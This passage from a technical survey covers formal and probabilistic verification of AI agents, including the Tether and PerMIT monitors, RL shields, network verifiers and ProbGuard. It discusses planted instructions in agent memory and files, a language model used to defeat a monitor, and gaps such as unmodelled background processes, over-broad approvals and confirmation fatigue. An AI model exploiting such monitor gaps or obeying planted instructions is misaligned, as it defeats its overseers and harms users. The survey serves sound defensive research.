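The Lean proofs cover the rules and the abstract actions. Some hold for any rule set in Tether's language. For instance, a new permission cannot override an existing prohibition, rule order makes no difference, and a denied action leaves all labels unchanged. Others concern the 24-rule set used in the experiments, which keeps secrets out of the agent's context, prevents secret data from leaving the local network, denies administrator rights to an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data, protects system files, and limits which hosts the agent may contact.

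No proof covers the translation from system calls to abstract actions. If the translation misses a copy, the monitor will use the wrong label and may allow a forbidden upload. The researchers tested the translation by fuzzing, which means running it on many automatically generated cases. Each case was a chain of file operations with known correct labels. The test software carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method, then compared Tether's labels and verdict with the correct ones. The researchers also had a language model try to defeat the system. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed the faults they found. Tether also depends on the operating system, the tracing software and the network proxy working correctly.

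The evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. For comparison, the researchers tested Auto Mode, a language-model monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, both with its default instructions and with Tether's rules added.

| Benchmark and monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
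| MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Auto Mode | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Auto Mode with rules | 82.4% | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena, Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena, Auto Mode | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena, Auto Mode with rules | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether was clearly better on the first benchmark. On the second, Auto Mode with the rules missed two attacks but blocked only a third as many harmless runs as Tether did.

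Of Tether's 74 false blocks, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task had not requested, and seven involved hosts that the task had not listed. A company might want to block those actions anyway. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents. These blocks resulted from Tether's cautious assumptions and affected about 1% of harmless runs.

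The 100% applies only to runs in which Tether could observe and model every action. Among the other runs that the researchers could replay, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required a judgement about content, such as whether a permitted edit to a program was malicious. Rules about data flow can't determine this. A further 36.3% and 71.5% used background processes or databases, whose internal data flows Tether doesn't model, though *Tether* does not make clear whether these percentages have the same base as the first pair. Tether can recognise these runs and block them or ask the user, but the paper gives no false-block rate for this stricter approach.

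The researchers also refined the rules by running them on benchmark traces and correcting those that blocked too much. They configured each task's permissions from its description, without using information about the attacks. The false-block rates could still be higher on unfamiliar work.

### Memory that lasts between sessions

An agent with long-term memory can store a planted instruction today and act on it next month, when nothing in the conversation looks suspicious. PerMIT, which Jiang and colleagues released in October 2026, treats everything that enters memory from tools or web pages as untrusted. The agent receives only a reference to such a memory and needs approval to read it or use it in an important action. The user, a language model or both can decide whether to approve, based on the exact content, its source and the user's original instruction.

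Lean proofs establish two properties for runs of any length. First, the user either typed each argument in a sensitive tool call or approved it for that tool. Second, if two runs have the same trusted starting state, user input and random choices but different untrusted memories, the agent behaves identically in both as long as the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions. The contents of untrusted memory can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays.

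The Lean proofs cover a single-user model of the software. They do not show that the deployed software matches the model, that its labels and displays are accurate, or that whoever operates the gate decides correctly. PerMIT also lets users share approved memories, but the proofs about sharing and parts of the treatment of batch approvals are only on paper.

An approval covers a value and a tool, but not the purpose or the other arguments. If a user approves a $20 payment to one account and a $2,000 payment to another, the agent may later pay $2,000 to the first account without asking again. Requiring approval for each complete transaction would prevent this, but the user would have to answer more questions.

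In tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks on memory, no attack succeeded when a language model operated the gate, but the gate's mistakes made the agent worse at ordinary tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the average score on these tasks was 97% with a perfect gate, 93% when the same model checked its own requests, and 83% when a small Qwen model checked them.

### Cautious labels and human exceptions

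Labels easily become more restrictive but are seldom relaxed. Once an agent reads a stranger's email, its context is untrusted for the rest of the task, and so is every file it then writes. Another agent that reads one of those files inherits the label. Without a way to make exceptions, the restrictions spread until they block useful work. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, they cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 93% to 20%.

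Better engineering can delay this. FIDES hides data that the planner does not need to read. Costa and colleagues also describe a method that finds the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those messages alone, so the new answer carries only their labels. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) identifies a separate line of research on finding another way to finish a task when labels block the current one.

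None of these methods helps when the user wants the agent to act on untrusted data. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of actions depended on tool results in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks in AgentDojo, but in about 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES's rules block the resulting payments. A genuine bill and a forged one can have the same label, so the label doesn't distinguish a payment the user wants from one they don't.

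Someone therefore has to authorise each exception, either in advance or during the run. Tether's users can list the hosts and files that a task needs. FIDES's designers can decide that a yes-or-no answer is safe enough to use. A company could trust any document that passes an automatic check for injections, but the guarantee would then be only as good as that check. *Flowsh* (2026), a shell that keeps labels on files between sessions, lets permitted flows proceed and sends violations to the agent's existing approval system.

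Approvals made during a run can use more information, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to "confirmation fatigue", in which users approve without checking. The problem is worse when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand were an attack, a monitor with Tether's overall false-block rate of 4.7% would stop about 47 harmless runs for every harmful one. After approving dozens of harmless requests in a row, a reviewer might easily approve a harmful one.

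## What can be verified about agents trained by reinforcement learning?

A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that maps states to actions. A robot or vehicle controller of this kind is easier to verify than the retail agent because it chooses from a short list of actions or sets a few numbers, such as speed and steering angle, and its network can be many thousands of times smaller than a language model.

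Engineers can try to prove properties of the agent's choices as well as of the software around it. They can block unsafe actions with a shield, calculate how a learned policy will behave in a model of its environment, or analyse the neural network directly.

### The environment as a Markov decision process

Most of this work describes the environment as a Markov decision process. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define it as a set of states S with a starting state, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent looks for a policy π that maximises the expected value of

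r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If earlier events matter, the state has to include a record of them.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to cross a junction that forklift trucks also use. If it crosses slowly, it gets across with probability 0.90, has to wait for a truck with probability 0.09, and collides with probability 0.01. If it crosses fast, it gets across with probability 0.90 and collides with probability 0.10. The slow action is therefore safe with probability 0.99 and the fast one with probability 0.90.

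A penalty for collisions does not guarantee that the robot will learn to cross slowly. If the time saved is worth more than the expected penalty, the robot earns the most reward by crossing fast, even if it sometimes collides. The robot may also need to collide many times during training before it learns to avoid collisions.

### Shields

A shield is a monitor that removes unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning. Their method computes a shield from a safety specification and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of everything the environment might do.

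One of their examples is a controller for a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. After opening or closing the valve, the controller must wait at least three seconds before changing it again.

The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because opening it at 94 could add six litres before the controller can close it again. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank. A monitor that checked only the next second would allow both mistakes, since neither breaks a rule immediately.

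To find these limits, the algorithm treats control as a game against the environment. It starts with all the safe states and removes any state from which the environment could force the system out of the set, whatever the controller does. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region W, and the shield allows an action only if it keeps the system in W. For the tank, the game has 602 states.

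The proof is again by induction. The system starts in W, every allowed action keeps it there, and W contains only safe states. Each state in W also has at least one allowed action, so the shield always leaves the agent a move. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if the environment, acting within the abstraction, could then force a violation.

This guarantee holds for the agent and shield together, during and after training, with any learning algorithm, but only if the environment behaves as the abstraction assumes. An inlet delivering 3 litres per second would break that assumption, and the tank could then overflow even if the shield worked as designed.

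The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. If the shield replaces actions, the designers can either penalise the unsafe choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Rewarding the unsafe choice this way gives the agent no reason to avoid it, and even a penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop choosing unsafe actions. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

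### When every action carries some risk

No way of crossing the warehouse junction is completely safe, so a shield that demanded absolute safety would forbid them all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare the risks instead. Let v(a) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation after action a, assuming the safest possible choices from then on. Let v\* be the smallest such value among the available actions. Their shield allows a only if

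δ · v(a) ≤ v\*

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves only the safest actions, and a value of 0 blocks nothing.

A designer could also compare probabilities of safety. Suppose an action must be at least 95% as safe as the safest one, and the shield looks ahead only to the end of the current attempt to cross. The safest action has a 0.99 probability of safety, so the threshold is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, and the shield blocks the fast crossing, which has a probability of 0.90. The rule of Jansen and colleagues also blocks the fast crossing for any δ above 0.1, because it is ten times as risky as the safest action.

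The two rules can give different results for small risks. An action with a 2% risk passes the 95% test, but with δ = 0.95, the rule of Jansen and colleagues would block it because it is twice as risky as crossing slowly.

Both rules always allow the safest action, so when every action is dangerous, the shield still lets the agent take a dangerous one.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man and on service robots in a warehouse. Shielded agents still committed some violations, but fewer than agents without the shield. They also collected more reward and needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes.

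Small risks also accumulate. If each crossing is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability of 100 safe crossings is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For a 99% chance of completing all 100 crossings safely, the risk per crossing would have to be about 0.01%. Heck, Macák and colleagues point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that standard probabilistic shields do not limit the total risk of a run, so each action can pass the local test while the policy as a whole exceeds the acceptable risk.

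They also prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. Suppose the limit is 50%, and chance sends a robot into a left or right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a crash. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one corridor, whether left or right, crashes half the time, which is acceptable. A policy that takes the shortcut in both corridors always crashes.

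When the robot chooses the left shortcut, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done on the right. If the shield allows both shortcuts, it fails to enforce the limit. If it blocks either one, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An "optimistic" shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far and permits only the safest actions once the total exceeds the limit. In their experiments, it blocked few actions, but its safety guarantee is weak. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst case for everything it cannot observe. It enforces the limit, but it blocked as much as a shield that enforces absolute safety. They also build shields from logs of earlier situations and actions. These enforce the limit and allow more actions than the pessimistic shield, but may need very large logs.

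*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the agent's remaining risk allowance to the state. With each action, the agent also chooses how to divide that allowance among the possible next states. Any policy that bases its choices only on the current state and allowance then stays within the overall limit. With an allowance of 10%, the warehouse robot could make ten crossings at 1% risk each. It would then have to stay where it was, if that was safe, because an eleventh crossing would exceed the limit.

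### Shields without a known model

Engineers rarely know the exact probability of a collision at a junction. Even Jansen and colleagues estimated how the other vehicles in their models move by counting those vehicles' past choices. If a robot has crossed a junction 300 times without an accident, the true risk could still be as high as about 1% per crossing, at 95% confidence.

Recent methods include uncertainty about transition probabilities in the model. An interval Markov decision process gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value, so the shield can assume the worst values in the range. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, because unrepresentative data could produce ranges that miss the true values. The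 shield also evaluates each action without counting the risk already taken, so total risk can accumulate.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the interval model itself and checks safety over a limited number of future steps. If the agent reaches a state where no action is safe enough, the shield allows only the safest action and those nearly as safe.

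For some simulators, software can write the formal model automatically. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for small grid worlds, including one where the agent has to cross slippery ground beside lava. A single command translates the simulator into a model, and the software computes the shield once before training. Users don't need to write or inspect the model, which makes shields much easier to try. However, the guarantee covers only the simulated world, and the method can't translate a real environment, such as a warehouse, because it has no source code.

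### Model checking a learned policy

A shield works with any policy. Engineers who have already trained an agent may instead want to calculate how dangerous that particular agent is. Once the policy is fixed, the agent has no choices left, so the decision process becomes a Markov chain, in which only chance determines the next state:

P_π(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′)

Let x(s) be the probability of eventually reaching a bad state from s. It is 1 in a bad state and 0 in any state from which the agent can no longer reach one. Everywhere else it is the average over the possible next states:

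x(s) = Σ P_π(s, s′) · x(s′)

For a robot that always crosses slowly and tries again after waiting, this gives x = 0.01 + 0.09x, so x = 0.01/0.91 ≈ 0.011, or a 1.1% risk per completed journey. This is slightly more than the 1% risk of a single attempt because the robot sometimes has to try more than once. A robot that always crosses fast has a risk of 10%.

*COOL-MC* (2022) describes a tool that automates this calculation by connecting OpenAI Gym, a standard toolkit for training agents, to the probabilistic model checker Storm. The tool starts in the initial state, runs the network to find the agent's action, and adds to the chain every state that might follow. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear, then passes the chain to Storm.

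COOL-MC runs the network instead of reasoning about its internal calculations, so a large network is not a major obstacle. The result covers one policy in one model. COOL-MC does not check that this model matches the environment the agent trained in, so the user has to establish that separately.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the method to an agent that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Storm calculates the patient's probability of survival under the learned policy. The researchers then remove one input at a time and repeat the calculation to see how much the policy depends on that input. They warn that the results may not transfer to real clinics. An earlier extension of COOL-MC, *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022), measures how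 much an attacker can change such probabilities by manipulating the agent's inputs.

The main limit is the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of moving objects. In the models that Jansen and colleagues use, a state records the position of every vehicle and whose turn it is to move. A warehouse with 100 locations and three vehicles has 100³ × 3 = 3 million states. With five vehicles, it has 50 billion, and storing an eight-byte number for each state would take 400 gigabytes.

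Adding the robot's tasks makes this worse. If each of 50 machines may or may not need inspection, the number of states is multiplied by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Jansen and colleagues avoid this by leaving the tasks out of the safety model, since they do not affect whether two vehicles collide. The resulting models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. COOL-MC instead explores only the states that the policy can reach, which helps most when the policy keeps the agent to a small part of the environment.

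### Bounding what a network can output

Many controllers receive continuous measurements, such as distance and speed, so no tool can run the network on every possible input. A network verifier instead calculates bounds on the output for a whole region of inputs.

Suppose a tiny network receives x, the closeness of an obstacle on a scale from 0 to 1, and produces a braking command

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

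where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A negative y would make the vehicle accelerate, so the requirement is y ≥ 0. For x between 0 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.5. Combining the extremes gives −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1, which does not prove the requirement. These bounds are too loose because no single x produces both extremes.

The verifier can split the region at x = 0.5. For x between 0 and 0.5, the second term is 0, so y lies between 0 and 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so y is at least 0. These two results prove the requirement for every x in the region.

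The leading tools combine this kind of splitting, called branch and bound, with tighter bounds and fast graphics processors. Verification is hard because each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. The verifier has to find bounds that rule out most of these at once.

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes each network as having 300 neurons in six layers, five inputs about the aircraft and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The original researchers' checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 checks within a time limit of about two minutes each. They proved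 the requirement in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. A task counts as solved if the tool proves the requirement or finds a valid counterexample. These are some of its results, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with a stability certificate | 275 | 80 of 80 |
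| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 (61.5%) |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Image classifier, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 (88.5%) |
| Image classifier, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every task for the largest network, VGG-16, and had the most trouble with some of the smaller ones. The VGG-16 tasks had an average time limit of 20 minutes, and some of them vary only a few pixels. The transformer tasks had a time limit of 100 seconds each, and their designers had removed the easy cases. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

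Verifiers can contain errors. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, far more than any other tool. However, the benchmark's designers had removed the cases where they could find counterexamples, so it would probably not expose a tool that wrongly reported proofs. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, and even α,β-CROWN gave one.

Vibecheck, the tool in second place, had no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The organisers eventually want to require a proof that other software can check, so that users would not have to trust the verifier itself.

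### From one decision to a whole journey

The ACAS Xu checks cover one piece of advice at a time. A network can give acceptable advice in every situation the checks cover and still steer two aircraft into a collision over several minutes. A guarantee about the whole flight also requires a model of how the aircraft move.

For continuous control, engineers often use a barrier function B, which assigns a number to each state. B must be negative in every unsafe state, and the controller must never let B go from 0 or above to below 0. An agent that starts with B ≥ 0 therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

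Take a robot that is driving towards a wall at distance d and speed v, with maximum braking b. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), so a suitable barrier function is

B(d, v) = d − v²/(2b)

At 2 metres per second, with braking of b = 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1 metre to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from the wall, it has B = 0.5 metres to spare, and the learned policy can take any action for the moment. When B falls to 0, full braking keeps it at exactly 0 until the robot stops at the wall. A shield can therefore let the policy drive until B approaches 0 and then apply the brakes. A real shield needs a margin for delays, and the proof fails if a wet floor reduces braking below b.

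Such a formula is hard to write for a complicated machine, so researchers instead train a second network to act as the certificate. Training doesn't guarantee that the certificate is correct, so they then use a verifier to check it at every state in a bounded region. The check has to combine the certificate, the controller and a model of how the machine moves. A competition benchmark called cersyve includes such checks for standard control tasks with two to six state variables. In 2026, three tools solved all 12 of its problems, proving six certificates correct and six wrong.

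A Lyapunov function is a different kind of certificate, whose value must fall as the system moves. It can show that a drone will settle into a stable hover, which a monitor that only blocks actions cannot guarantee. On the 275-parameter drone benchmark in the table, which checks such a function, α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 requirements and refuted the other 12. To make verification easier, the designers replaced the drone's flight equations with a small network that approximates them. The proofs cover that approximation within a limited range of states. A guarantee about the real drone would also need a bound on the approximation's error.

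Other tools calculate every state that a controller and vehicle could reach together within a given time. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, can do this for a car that has to keep a safe distance. This method needs no certificate, but the result covers only the period examined.

### Rounding errors

Many verifiers ignore rounding, which depends on the order of a calculation. With 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, a computer evaluates (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 as 0, because the addition rounds away the 1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

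A verifier may correctly prove that a braking command is never negative when computed exactly, while the vehicle's computer produces a slightly negative one. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke the requirement on one machine but not on another, so they had to publish two sets of results, one strict and one that allowed a small tolerance.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues fixed the reference software and gave full marks to counterexamples whose outputs came within 0.0001 of breaking the requirement. Such a counterexample does not count against a tool that reports a proof. Under these rules, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs on an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 tasks, while two other tools each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the competition accepted both a proof and a counterexample for at least one task.

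Engineers can reduce this rounding problem by using the verifier PyRAT, which accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. They can also prove a stricter requirement, such as a braking command of at least 0.001, if that margin is larger than any possible rounding error. In either case, the proof has to match the software and hardware that will run the network. COOL-MC avoids part of the problem by recording the actions the network chose, although a different machine might choose differently in a borderline state.

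### What happens at the size of a language model

None of these methods currently works on a whole language model. Koohestani (2025) notes in *AgentGuard* that verifying a neural network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and considers exhaustive verification of large language models infeasible. Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the Agent-C experiments, has over 400,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers on which α,β-CROWN solved 61.5% of tasks. A faster verifier would also need a defined set of inputs to check. For a camera image, engineers can specify how much each pixel may change, but no similar formula covers every way of phrasing a request.

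Shields and model checking are hard to apply to language-model agents for a different reason, which is that the agent's state includes all the text in its context. Engineers can instead apply these methods to a much coarser model of the agent, with states such as "tests passed" and "tests failed". Koohestani estimates the probabilities for such a model from the agent's traces. The result depends on whether the coarse states capture what matters for the property being checked.

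A small network that works alongside the language model is more practical to verify. The competition's safeNLP benchmark contains two classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate, unverified language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generated many rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

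The best tools solved all 1,080 of these tasks, but the requirement held in only 418 (39%). Some of the failures may be harmless, because a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence. A new rewording could also fall outside the box, where a proof's guarantee doesn't apply.

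## What can be guaranteed only with a probability?

A monitor can enforce exact rules on the retail agent's tool calls, but whether the agent describes a warranty correctly depends on the text the language model generates. Engineers usually estimate from sample runs how often that text is wrong.

In principle, the failure probability for a single request has an exact value. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The exact chance of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all the bad answers. But Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that there are far too many possible answers to compute this sum.

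Nazeri and colleagues instead compute part of the sum by searching for harmful answers to one prompt and adding up the probabilities of those they find. If the classifier that labels the answers is correct, the model's probability of giving a harmful answer to that prompt is at least this total. The search can miss harmful answers, so the total isn't an upper limit. For that, engineers usually rely on sampling.

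### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose an agent fails each run with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other runs. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

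For 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A single failure in 3,000 runs would raise it to about 0.16%. An agent that fails once in every 1,000 runs would still complete 3,000 runs without a failure about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about 3 million clean runs.

The guarantee covers the failure rate of one agent, with a specific model, prompt and tools, on tasks like those in the test. It doesn't identify which runs will fail. The 95% describes how reliably the method produces a correct bound over many tests, not the probability that this agent's failure rate is below the bound.

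The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports on 9,000 outputs per model from 90 prompts. Gemma did not refuse in 14.14% of cases. If every non-refusal counts as a failure, a million such requests would produce about 141,000 failures. The strictest definition counts only outputs with harmful content.

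### Learning a Markov chain from traces

A sampling bound gives one number for all runs, but a monitor needs an estimate that changes as a run becomes more dangerous. Engineers can get such an estimate by learning a Markov chain from recorded traces. They assign each step of a trace to one of a few states, count how often one state follows another, and turn the counts into probabilities. If the agent was "working" in 1,000 recorded steps and "risky" in the next step for 100 of them, the estimated probability of moving from "working" to "risky" is 0.1.

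Suppose the traces give these estimates:

| Current state | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Risky | 0.1 |
| Working | Finished | 0.9 |
| Risky | Failed | 0.2 |
| Risky | Working | 0.8 |

Let w be the probability of eventual failure from "working" and r the probability from "risky". Then

w = 0.1r and r = 0.2 + 0.8w

Substituting the second equation into the first gives w = 0.02 + 0.08w, so w = 0.02/0.92 ≈ 0.022. An agent that starts in "working" has about a 2.2% chance of failure. Once it turns risky, the chance is about 22%. A monitor that intervenes when the chance of failure exceeds 10% would step in only when the agent became risky.

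These figures are only as accurate as the transition probabilities, which are estimated from counts. If the 0.1 came from 10 transitions in 100 steps, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.18. The chance of failure could then be between 1% and 4%, even if the other probabilities were exact.

### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *Pro2Guard*) describes a monitor that works this way. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three yes-or-no facts define its state: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. This gives at most eight states, and the designers remove any that are impossible.

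A dangerous transition that never occurs in the traces would get a probability of zero. ProbGuard therefore adds one to the count of every transition that the designers consider possible. If a risky state has two possible successors and the agent left it 20 times without failing, the estimated chance of failure at the next step is 1/22, or 4.5%.

While the agent runs, ProbGuard estimates the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If the estimate falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. A warning doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid the danger.

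Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give an accuracy bound for the learned chain. If P is the true probability of staying safe and P̂ is the estimate, then with enough traces

Pr(|P̂ − P| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. By the paper's calculations, this takes between 530 and about 100,000 traces for the household tasks, and a weaker version of the guarantee takes 185 to 1,016 for driving. The tested chains used only 30 traces for each task or scenario, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Even with enough traces, an error of 10 percentage points is large for rare failures, since the true risk could be 12% when the estimate is 2.2%.

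The driving experiments used the Apollo simulator, whose software combines neural networks and hand-written code but contains no language model. ProbGuard warned of the violation in all seven test scenarios. The table shows average warning times for the scenarios with the shortest and longest warnings, together with the false-alarm rate on separate, safe runs:

| Threshold θ | Shortest warning | Longest warning | False alarms |
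|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The 38.66-second warning came at a threshold that also flagged every safe run, so a driver would have no reason to act on it. At the threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. Compared with the warnings at that threshold, those from an earlier monitor, REDriver, at its strictest setting came earlier in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so it is unclear which monitor is better.

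The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old language model, in a simulated home:

| Intervention | Unsafe rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. The agent completed 47.74% of tasks, which is 80.4% of its original completion rate. At least 38% of runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task, rising to at least 87% with the strictest stopping rule.

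These results show that rough estimates can help an agent avoid danger, but the agent completes substantially less work. Warnings led to fewer violations and more completed tasks than stopping at θ = 0.5. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues compare ProbGuard with AgentSpec on token use and the effort of writing rules, but report no unsafe rate for AgentSpec on these tasks, so it is unclear how much prediction adds to an ordinary monitor. Dantas and colleagues cite the 65.37% as evidence for run-time monitoring, but they give seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

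### AgentGuard

ProbGuard learns its Markov chain before deployment and then keeps it fixed. AgentGuard, which Koohestani presented in 2025, learns a Markov decision process, updates it while the agent runs, and regularly passes it to the model checker Storm.

Koohestani applied AgentGuard to RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. The agent's states include "collect information", "try to fix the bug" and "fix failed". In one illustration, after forming a hypothesis about the bug, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%. AgentGuard can use such figures to estimate the chance of a successful repair or the expected number of steps. If the expected number is very high, the agent may be stuck in a loop, and the operator can stop it.

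This proof of concept shows that the software can connect to a real agent and produce such estimates. Koohestani doesn't measure how accurate the estimates are or whether acting on them prevents failures. The example also concerns success and cost more than safety.

One of its main queries returns the maximum probability of success. In a Markov decision process, this is the probability if the agent always makes the best available choice, so it may be far above the agent's real success rate. For a safety property, an engineer could compute the maximum probability of failure, which is a cautious estimate.

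### States that leave out history

Both tools rely on people to define the states, and they may leave out history that affects what happens next. Suppose that in the small example above, an agent that has just returned from "risky" enters "risky" again with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. Its true chance of failure is then 3.3% at the start of a run and 16.7% after one such return.

A chain learned from many of these traces would combine both situations in one "working" state. It would correctly give 3.3% for the whole run, but would also give 3.3% just after a near miss, when the true risk is five times as high, so a monitor set to intervene at 10% would fail to act. A separate state for "working after a near miss" would fix this, but more traces would not. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy bound doesn't cover errors caused by poorly chosen states.

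### Runs that share a cause

The rule of three assumes independent runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, resets the simulator to a fresh random state before each episode. Testers of a language-model agent can also reset its database and memory, but they often reuse the same prompts. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 runs without a failure, but the runs repeat 30 customer scripts 100 times each, and whether the agent fails depends only on the script. The test then contains only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

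*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) points out that when an agent works in a loop, memory, changes to the environment and an attacker's progress all persist from one iteration to the next, so a constant failure rate per iteration is only a modelling assumption.

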